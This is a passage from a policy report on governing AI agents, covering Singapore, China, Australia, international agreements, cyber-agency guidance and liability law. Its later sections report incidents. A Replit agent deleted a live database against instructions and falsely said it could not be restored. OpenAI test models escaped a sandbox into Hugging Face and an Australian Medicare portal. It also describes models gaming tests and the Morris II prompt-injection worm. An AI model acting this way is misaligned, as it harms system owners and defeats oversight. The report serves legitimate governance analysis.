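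Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think American warnings about loss of control assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. In their view, people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. The Hugging Face break-in made that argument harder to defend, because it depends on the limits holding. Framework 2.0 and the Opinions, both official Chinese documents, do address loss of control, although the Opinions give far more space to industrial use.

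### Why Singapore and China moved early

Both governments wanted companies to use agents and saw risk as an obstacle. MDDI says agents can take over repetitive work and free staff for more valuable tasks, but their access to sensitive data and their power to make payments or change records create new risks. It also expects people to over-trust capable agents. IMDA says it wants companies to adopt agents with greater confidence, which resembles NIST's reason for its programme on agent standards. Singapore also has a regional interest because it leads the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

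In August 2025 China's government set a target for agents and new-generation smart devices to exceed 70% adoption by 2027. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes the Opinions as a way to carry out that programme, and Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) also links them to the 70% target. An official at the Administration said that agents on phones and in the cloud were already in large-scale use, and that their autonomy and extensive permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour.

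IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that older Chinese rules left some of these problems unaddressed because they concentrated on content, algorithms and data protection. Research on open-source agents had since revealed stolen credentials, leaks of company data and successful prompt injections. Industrial strategy may also have motivated the Opinions. China Policy notes that they appeared just over two weeks after China blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents. The timing fits its view that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive, but it does not establish why the three agencies wrote the Opinions.

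*Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong, contrasts China's top-down approach, which sets 19 priority uses in sectors such as energy and banking, with Singapore's bottom-up one. The contrast is fair for the choice of sectors, since the Chinese state names the industries where it wants agents, while Singapore collects companies' existing practices and publishes the best ones. The contrast is less clear for everyday products, which China mostly leaves to platforms and industry associations.

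### Australia's three tiers

Reid and colleagues wrote a report for Australia's industry department on what happens when agents from different companies interact. Neither Singapore's advice to individual deployers nor China's proposed register deals with the whole of this problem. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What it could look like for the cafés | Basis for trust |
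|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | The chain runs a stock-counting agent and a purchasing agent | The chain knows where both agents came from |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under rules they have agreed or a marketplace has set | The chain's agent buys from wholesalers' agents on a shared marketplace | The marketplace's rules and shared systems |
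| Open environments | No central authority | The chain's agent finds an unknown seller's agent on the internet | Whatever the chain can verify, which may be nothing |

Structured messages show why ordinary safeguards weaken from one tier to the next. In an example from the report, a contractor asks a company's assistant to book a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes the request on in plain prose, and a booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the assistant has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent sees that the departure airport is blank and stops to ask.

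A company that runs both agents can impose the form. The café chain cannot impose it on a wholesaler, so a marketplace's operator has to require it of everyone. The open internet has no operator, so there the chain depends on strangers having adopted the same voluntary standard.

Investigating a failure gets harder in the same way. Suppose the chain has paid for milk it didn't want. If both agents are its own, it can read both logs. On a marketplace, the wholesaler holds half the record and has a reason to withhold it if its own agent was at fault, so the chain needs marketplace rules that require disclosure. If the seller is unknown, the chain may have nobody to ask. Reid and colleagues find that authorisation, oversight and evaluation also become harder. The problems of the simpler tiers remain too, so a company on the open internet faces all of them.

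A company can easily misjudge its tier. A wholesaler that built a sales agent for human customers may think it governs every agent involved. Once the cafés' agent starts writing to the sales agent, the wholesaler may not notice that it is now part of a system with an agent it does not control.

Some failures occur even when one company controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems. In another study they cite, one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents built on the same model miss the same problems and tend to agree with one another. A second agent checking the cafés' orders may therefore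 help less than a person or a fixed spending limit.

Evidence is thinner for the two outer tiers, since few organisations yet connect their agents deliberately. The report is analysis, not government policy. The department funded and published it but states that it does not commit the government to any course of action. Reid and colleagues write for companies, policymakers, researchers and standards bodies, and for each risk they identify who, if anyone, is in a position to act. They make no policy recommendations, even for risks where they find that nobody is in a position to act.

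### Which risks the documents treat in detail

The six agent risks receive very different treatment in the three documents.

| Risk | Singapore's framework | China's Opinions | Australian report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken actions | Detailed advice on testing, approval and gradual release | General calls for testing and human review | Mainly how one agent's mistake spreads to others |
| Actions beyond authority | Detailed advice on permissions and identity | Three levels of decision-making, without details | How agents pass authority to one another |
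| Prompt injection | Controls on tools and outside content, with test results | Research on detecting attacks | How malicious instructions spread between agents |
| Unintended goals | Brief, mostly as misread instructions | Brief, as loss of operational control | Brief, as a gap between instruction and interpretation |
| Failures among interacting agents | A list of problems and some controls | Plans for identity, registration and conflict resolution | The main subject |
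| Unclear responsibility | Roles within a company and terms for suppliers' contracts | Platform rules that define rights and duties | How to trace a failure through several agents |

For the failures of single agents, Reid and colleagues refer readers to other guidance, including Singapore's framework and the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. Agencies in the United Kingdom and Canada co-wrote that joint guidance, so it is official advice in those countries too. France's data protection authority has published a note on agents and data protection, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

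Singapore's framework is more permissive than the joint guidance, which on a strict reading rules out connecting the café chain's payment account to an agent. Under Singapore's advice, the chain could connect the account if it capped what the agent can spend, required approval for large or unusual payments, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. IMDA advises against using the open-source agent OpenClaw with its permissive default settings in any system that handles financial transactions, but it presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as a useful example.

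## What do international agreements and reports say about agents?

The main international documents that bind states or set out their shared aims say little about AI agents, and the documents that discuss agents in detail are not binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but its obligations cover AI systems in general. Cyber agencies in five countries have published the most detailed advice on agents, which is voluntary. None of these documents settles which government must act when an agent run in one country damages systems in another.

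### A treaty and several declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, but the convention binds only states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to take effect.

The convention's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's and acknowledges that systems vary in autonomy, so it covers agents without naming them. If a city used an agent to allocate market stalls, for example, a state bound by the convention would have to provide for oversight suited to that use and a remedy for any trader whose rights the agent violated. But the convention does not specify which tools the agent may use or which of its decisions need a person's approval.

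Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to address the risks from those companies in some other way. Under either approach, the cafés' purchasing agent would probably matter little, because the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and an order for four hundred unwanted cartons of milk doesn't threaten any of these.

The convention is clearer than the EU AI Act about agents that escape from a test. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that broke out of a test and copied patients' records would plausibly meet that condition. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

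The declarations from the international AI summits create no legal duties. The first, signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 by 28 countries and the EU, recognised the risks of misusing or losing control of the most advanced AI. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that an AI system's ability to evade human oversight or replicate without permission could create severe risks. They also called for more evidence on highly agentic systems, and for safeguards such as meaningful human oversight. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement.

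Later summits moved towards access and economic development. The Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, gave little space to loss of control. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 also focused on spreading AI's benefits. India's technology minister, in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, tied AI safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data. Those are reasonable priorities for countries with few AI companies, but because of them, the summits' most specific language on agents is still in a 2024 statement, written before most of today's agents existed.

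The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations. In the first, adopted by consensus in March 2024, the Assembly asked states and others not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This request could apply to agents, as it could to any other AI system. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons separately, and a rule on weapons would not cover agents used for other purposes, such as sending payments.

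### What the evidence reports add

The *International AI Safety Report* also began at Bletchley, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it can inform governments about loss of control but does not settle who should be liable for an agent's actions or which agents governments should restrict.

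The report finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. For example, a purchasing agent might reject every false invoice in a test it recognised, then pay one while working for a real café. If models often do this, regulators can depend less on duties that rely on testing before release, including some in the EU AI Act.

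Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave people exposed to harm. Agents make it harder to decide when to act because their abilities change quickly. In February 2026, they could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, gives more attention to how governments might respond. It describes the governance of agents as "in its infancy", with few researchers working on it while investment in building agents accelerates. Its discussion of agents relies on other people's research, including the IAPS field guide, so it is better read as a survey of proposals than as new evidence.

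Scholars have looked for rules for AI agents in the law of agency, among other places. This law governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A company can pay a human buyer a bonus for good work, monitor the buyer and punish disloyalty. As ITU explains, these remedies assume that the buyer acts at human speed and in ways people can understand. An AI agent may act faster than that and in ways people can't understand.

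ITU discusses proposals to reduce the liability of companies that log and disclose what their agents do. A café chain that used an agent to order from a wholesaler would then have a reason to keep tamper-evident records, which could help the wholesaler prove that the agent had placed an order. But if the law also reduced the damages the chain had to pay, the wholesaler might prove its case and still not recover its loss. Reducing fines instead would leave the wholesaler's claim intact. ITU also wants workers and governments in poorer countries to help decide what agents record and who can inspect it.

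ITU warns that interacting agents may secretly collude, spread errors or pass on "agent worms". Researchers demonstrated one such worm, Morris II, in 2024. It used a malicious prompt that an AI email assistant would copy into its own messages, spreading it to other assistants. Companies can isolate agents or have one agent question another, but ITU considers these defences basic. ITU also found that merchants lacked common ways to verify an agent's identity and rules on who pays when an agent makes a mistake. NIST's later identity principles begin to address verification but not who pays.

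### The cyber agencies' guidance

Cyber agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and weak accountability. They advise organisations to consider doing a repetitive task another way, or dropping it, before they deploy an agent. A café chain, for example, might find that a standing order for milk works well enough.

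If an organisation does want an agent, the guidance divides the work among those who build, sell and operate it.

| Stage | Main audience | Examples of the advice | What it could mean for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity and refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted register | The payment service rejects a program that only claims to be the cafés' agent |
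| Development | Developers and vendors | Test with hostile inputs in an isolated environment; keep a safe version to return to | The firm sends the agent false invoices before any customer uses it |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Start with little access and autonomy, and expand after continued evaluation | One café lets the agent order milk before the others do |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor every action and require a person's approval for high-impact ones | A manager must approve a change to a supplier's bank details |

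The agencies want the designer or operator, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise the agent could treat a large payment as routine and skip the check. They also want software to verify permission at each request. In one scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on approvals granted when it started. An attacker who has taken over its scheduling tool uses those approvals to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

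Some of the agencies' advice addresses weaknesses that ordinary software doesn't have. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the agencies recommend a standard format without sales language. They also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. That would have stopped the patching agent in their best-known example from erasing the firewall's records.

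Other recommendations are less convincing. The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderately important actions, and adding a person for high-stakes ones. But Reid and colleagues warn that agents sharing a model may miss the same errors, so three approvals could be little more reliable than one. The agencies also recommend monitoring agents' internal reasoning as well as their actions. A firm of ten people would struggle to review the resulting logs, which the agencies acknowledge can be huge and repetitive.

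The guidance restricts agents to low-risk tasks, but much of its advice is about high-impact actions because one of its aims is to stop an agent approved for minor work from moving into riskier activities by itself. In a July follow-up on agents in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that AI-specific measures should add to ordinary security, not replace it.

### What a management standard can reach

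ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. To meet it, an organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its results and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that it does so, and companies may seek certification to show to foreign customers.

An auditor at the café chain could ask who is responsible for the purchasing agent, whether it keeps event logs, and how the chain has divided duties with the agent's supplier. The answers would show if nobody supervises the agent. But the certificate would cover the chain's management, not the agent's performance, and a well-managed company's agent can still pay a fraudster. The standard sets no spending limit or maximum error rate.

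The organisation also decides what its management system covers. The chain could certify its use of recruitment software but not its purchasing agent, so a wholesaler would have to read the scope of the certificate before relying on it. The standard also gives the chain no power over the wholesaler's agent. A contract could require the wholesaler to hold a certificate too, but it would not bind a stranger whose agent operates on the open internet.

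### When an agent crosses a border

Suppose a company in Canada runs an agent to find medical suppliers. The agent gets into a hospital's ordering system in Brazil and disrupts deliveries, although nobody told it to. Someone then has to notify Brazil, establish who was responsible, and coordinate the repair.

Whether a developer must notify a foreign government when its agent enters that government's systems depends first on domestic law. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California, and the EU AI Act requires them to report to European authorities. Neither requires them to alert the foreign government. The Council of Europe's convention asks its parties to exchange information about AI's significant effects on rights, but sets no deadline or procedure for emergencies. The Five Eyes guidance encourages organisations to share information about threats, but creates no duty to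 notify another state.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that the American and Chinese governments would each need to make large AI companies report serious incidents before the two could notify each other. He thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. If a developer used all of the 15 days that SB 53 usually allows for reporting, a foreign government might be told about an intrusion two weeks after discovering it.

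The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that they would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would keep the number of alerts manageable, but it would exclude incidents in which an agent entered a sensitive system and did no visible damage, which may be the ones most easily mistaken for espionage.

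To attribute an intrusion, investigators must trace the agent to whoever launched it, which is a technical task, and then determine whether a government was behind it, which is a legal one. Under the usual rules of international law, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the state instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. If an agent acted without instructions, there may be no state responsible for the intrusion itself, though states also have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state.

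A victim government may not believe that explanation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Logs could help, but a company in the accused country would hold them, and sharing them might reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses.

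Countries that want to respond jointly can build on some older arrangements. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime gives its members 24-hour contact points for criminal investigations. But China is not a member, and the convention's offence of illegal access requires intent, so it is a poor fit for cases where nobody instructed the agent to gain access. No comparable arrangement determines who can order a foreign operator to stop its agent, who preserves the evidence, or who pays for repairs. These gaps already matter in practice, because OpenAI's agents have entered an Australian government health data portal.

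### The US-China dialogue

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

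The September announcement left most of the channel's design open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House text, notes that the text gave no start date, no list of incidents that would justify using the channel and no account of what each side would disclose. Shortly before the leaders met again in November, an investor quoted by The Straits Times was still asking how the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

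US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the talks with China, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods might eventually help with agents, but they would be less useful during an incident, when officials need to know whom to call.

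At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement released after the talks that included this understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would not apply to a civilian company's agent.

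*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. As of early December, neither government appears to have published results from that round or operating rules for the incident channel. By then, the dialogue had produced a commitment to keep talking, a promised channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

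## Do laws that never mention agents already cover them?

Existing law covers much of what agents do. If a purchasing agent orders the wrong milk, leaks a sick note or pays a fraudster, contract, negligence or data protection law will often give someone a claim and impose a duty on someone else. These laws work best when the injured party knows whose agent caused the loss and the loss is large enough to sue over. Existing law worked less well in mid-2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face and of an Australian government agency. Computer-misuse offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and no law clearly required OpenAI to warn the Australian government promptly.

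### The case against a gap

Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) argues for relying on ordinary liability. When Australian phone networks failed and many people could not reach the emergency number, the public blamed the companies that ran the networks, not their computers. In the 1960s people blamed the computer, until they learned that the faults lay in badly written programs or wrong data. On this view, an agent that breaks into a website is another faulty program, and either the person who instructed it or the company that made it should pay. If nobody can tell which was at fault, the victim should be able to recover the whole loss from either one and leave them to divide it.

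Most laws apply whatever tool a person uses. A builder who knocks down a neighbour's wall is liable whether he used a hammer or a digger, even if no law mentions diggers. If the same is true of agents, the tiny number of federal documents that mention multi-agent risk is weak evidence of how well the law protects people.

General law also has practical advantages over rules written specifically for agents. It needs no definition of an agent, so a change in system design can't make it obsolete, and it applies to small firms as well as large developers. Agent-specific rules could weaken protection if companies persuaded courts that following them was enough to show reasonable care.

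### How general law reaches an agent's act

American lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it. The drafters' commentary notes that AI might one day let these programs act autonomously, and suggests that courts could then read the definition in light of that ability. If the cafés' agent orders four hundred cartons from a wholesaler's agent, the chain is probably bound by the order.

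The chain might reply that the order was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered that kind of defence in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault in the software of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had caused two trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2, one of the traders, must have known the price was an error. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, found nothing that made the contracts void, and held Quoine liable. A wholesaler could probably hold the chain to a mistaken order on the same reasoning, unless the wholesaler knew of the error or had designed its software to exploit such errors.

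Negligence law covers people who have no such contract, and it also covers some false statements that one party to such a contract makes to the other. It makes a person or company liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied it to an airline whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

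Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, they can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. When several companies are liable for the same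 damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, as Crooked Timber proposes.

The directive would protect a person whose home agent deleted years of family photographs. It would not help the café chain, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes purely financial losses and data used for professional purposes.

Data protection law covers what agents do by regulating the company that decides how to use personal data. Suppose the cafés' agent emails an employee's sick note to a supplier. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the chain would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak was unlikely to put the employee at risk. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that the legal definition of a breach includes accidents and has never required a human culprit. Consumer law also applies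 whatever tool a business uses, so if a shop's sales agent invents a discount, the shop can't escape a claim of misleading customers by blaming the software.

Computer-misuse law makes it a crime to enter a system without authorisation, and in the United States it also lets some victims sue. Amazon sued Perplexity under it in November 2025 because the AI company's shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. Intent is easier to argue when, as in this case, the company built the agent to do what the other side complains of.

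Laws for specific industries sometimes require precautions before anything goes wrong. In August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The securities regulator later fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to have risk controls in place before an order reaches the market. The regulator did not have to show that anyone at Knight intended the trades. The same rule would apply if a broker replaced that program with an AI agent.

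### Where general law strains

Criminal law has the most trouble with agents because guilt usually depends on what a person knew or intended. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act applies only if a person intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 is broader, because it includes "causing an act to be done" and recklessness about the damage can be enough. But Mondaq points out that the recklessness concerns the effects of an act someone knowingly did, so the section probably doesn't cover an operator who had no idea that its agent would attack anyone.

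The problem is milder in contract law. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic (they always gave the same output for the same input), so the court could rely on what the programmer intended. The small firm that wrote the harness for the cafés' agent can't predict how the model will answer a particular wholesaler. A court may have to consider what the chain wanted when it set the agent to work, or hold the chain to whatever the agent agreed to.

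In negligence, the question is usually whether a reasonable company would have foreseen that kind of harm. It does not have to have predicted the exact event, so a company may still be liable even if it did not expect the agent to act as it did. Arguing that a harm was unforeseeable also gets harder over time, as risks become better documented. In 2022, a firm might have argued that nobody could foresee an attack through hidden text in an invoice. By late 2026, cyber agencies in several countries had described this type of attack, called prompt injection, in detail, and a claimant could use their voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have known.

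Foreseeability would matter less if courts treated agents like employees. An employer must generally pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it took every reasonable precaution. According to Mondaq, it is an open question whether courts will extend this rule, known as vicarious liability, to a company whose AI agent does something unlawful.

Causation is hard to prove for a different reason. Crooked Timber concedes that investigators may be able to reconstruct what an agent did without being able to tell why from the model's hundreds of billions of parameters. That makes the model hard to repair, but it need not defeat a negligence claim, because a claimant can often win by showing that an obvious precaution was missing and would have prevented the loss. If the payment account had no spending limit, the café chain does not need to know why the model paid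 a stranger $30,000. It does need the logs, which the small firm or the developer may hold.

Recovering the loss is harder when several companies are involved, even if fault is clear. The small firm might owe the chain the full $30,000 but have neither the money nor insurance. It might have a good claim against the model's developer, but their contract might cap what the developer has to pay. Making each company liable for the whole loss protects the victim, but the loss then falls on whichever company is easiest to find and able to pay, which may not be the one that could have prevented the harm.

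General law also tends to apply only after harm has occurred, and a court can award money but can't make leaked data secret again. Crooked Timber argues that the prospect of paying damages will make companies more careful and lead many of them to stop giving agents passwords and the ability to make payments. That is plausible for large, visible losses, but much less so for losses that are small or hidden, or that fall on people who never learn whose agent was involved.

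### A coding agent that deleted its user's database

The objection is strongest when a paying customer suffers the damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community called SaaStr, was testing a coding agent sold by the software company Replit. According to his public posts, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

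Contract law was the most relevant general law because Lemkin knew which company had supplied the agent, had an agreement with that company and could show what had happened. Negligence was a possible second claim, but many courts restrict claims for purely financial loss, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

If the GDPR applied to the records, the deletion could also have been a personal data breach, because the definition includes accidental loss. Lemkin's company, which was in charge of the data, would have had to give any required notice, and Replit would have had to tell the company about the breach. If the records were recovered quickly and completely, the company probably would not have had to tell a regulator.

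No AI-specific law required anyone to report the incident. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect two weeks later and California's SB 53 the following January, and neither was written for an incident this small. No authority appears to have acted, and it is hard to argue that one should have, since the customer got his data back and the company fixed the product.

The result might have been worse for a customer with a smaller audience and no way to recover the data. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid in the past year. If a café chain paid $50 a month for an agent that destroyed $80,000 worth of records, such a clause could limit the chain's compensation to $600. Existing contract law would still cover the dispute, but in many places it would enforce the limit between two businesses.

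### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safety filters to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. The models escaped that environment into part of Hugging Face's production systems, where, according to Mondaq, they reached some internal datasets and service credentials. OpenAI believes they were looking for solutions to the test, and says it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack.

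Both companies are American, so the main criminal statute is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Like the British law, it requires intentional access without authorisation. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended such access, and the company's public account contains little evidence of that.

A negligence claim looks stronger. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computer systems, so an attempt to break into one was not a remote possibility. There had also been earlier signs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that, according to researchers, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May and used them in apparent attempts to find a way in. The researchers found no evidence that those attempts succeeded. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, "some early signals"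 should have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI apparently did not notice the May activity at the time. This is a bigger problem for a prosecutor than for Hugging Face, because a prosecutor must generally prove what the company actually knew, while Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would have been watching. Hugging Face would still have to prove its losses, such as the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems.

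Hugging Face could not have brought any claim at first, because it did not know whom to blame. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could say only that an autonomous agent seemed to have carried out the attack, running on a model it could not identify. OpenAI came forward five days later and said it had learned of the incident from Hugging Face's disclosure. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. Crooked Timber's proposal to let the victim sue either the user or the maker doesn't help a victim who can't identify either of them.

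Most of the clear reporting duties fell on the victim, Hugging Face. If the intrusion affected personal data protected by the GDPR, the company had 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify a regulator. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires companies within its scope to give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. According to Mondaq, these deadlines are the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement while it was still working out whose data was involved.

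OpenAI's duties were less certain. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it is disputed whether the Act applies to models under test. Whether this incident was "serious" also depends on consequences that investigators were still establishing. In any case, the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August. SB 53 would have required a report to California only if the incident met one of its narrow criteria, such as the one for models that deceive their developer. Neither law gave OpenAI a deadline for telling Hugging Face.

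Authorities acted anyway, mostly by asking for information. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that its agent had left for itself, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such orders are valuable because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence of what the agents did before they reached Hugging Face. The AI Office sent its own questions in August. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", as Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). By early December none of these steps had led to a public finding that OpenAI had broken the law.

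### The Medicare statistics portal

The intrusion in Australia happened first but became public later. In the early hours of 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that the model had read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file on the server, according to an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

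Early press reports left it unclear whether someone had been using the agent for ordinary research. OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that it was an internal evaluation in which models tried to answer questions about Australia. The company was therefore both the developer and the user, so the case differs from Crooked Timber's example, in which a customer types a request into ChatGPT or Claude and then disputes the blame with the company. Nobody had to trace responsibility through a chain of firms in this case or the one at Hugging Face, so the remaining difficulties were not about how to divide it.

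The obvious general law to consider was the Australian offence of unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls agents "a poor fit" for such offences. An agent has no legal personality and cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company behind it had them. That is very difficult when the operator did not direct or foresee the act. Australian law can attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. Prosecutors might use this rule against OpenAI, but they would need evidence about how it ran its tests.

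Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the same publication that Australia should prosecute. He said OpenAI could have prevented the hack by disconnecting its computer from the internet. That criticism fits the Hugging Face test better, since OpenAI meant to keep those models offline. An agent assigned to look up statistics needed some internet access, so the fair question is what else OpenAI should have done to limit and monitor it.

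Ordinary civil claims would have achieved little. The government could have tried to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, but Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor". Damages that small would hardly change the behaviour of a company as large as OpenAI, even though an agent that ignores a refusal from a government server could do far more harm elsewhere. Australia's rules on notifying data breaches concern personal information, and none appears to have leaked.

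The table shows how long the news took to reach the people who needed it. The dates come from Information Age's description of documents that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of its models' past activity | 54 |
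| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |
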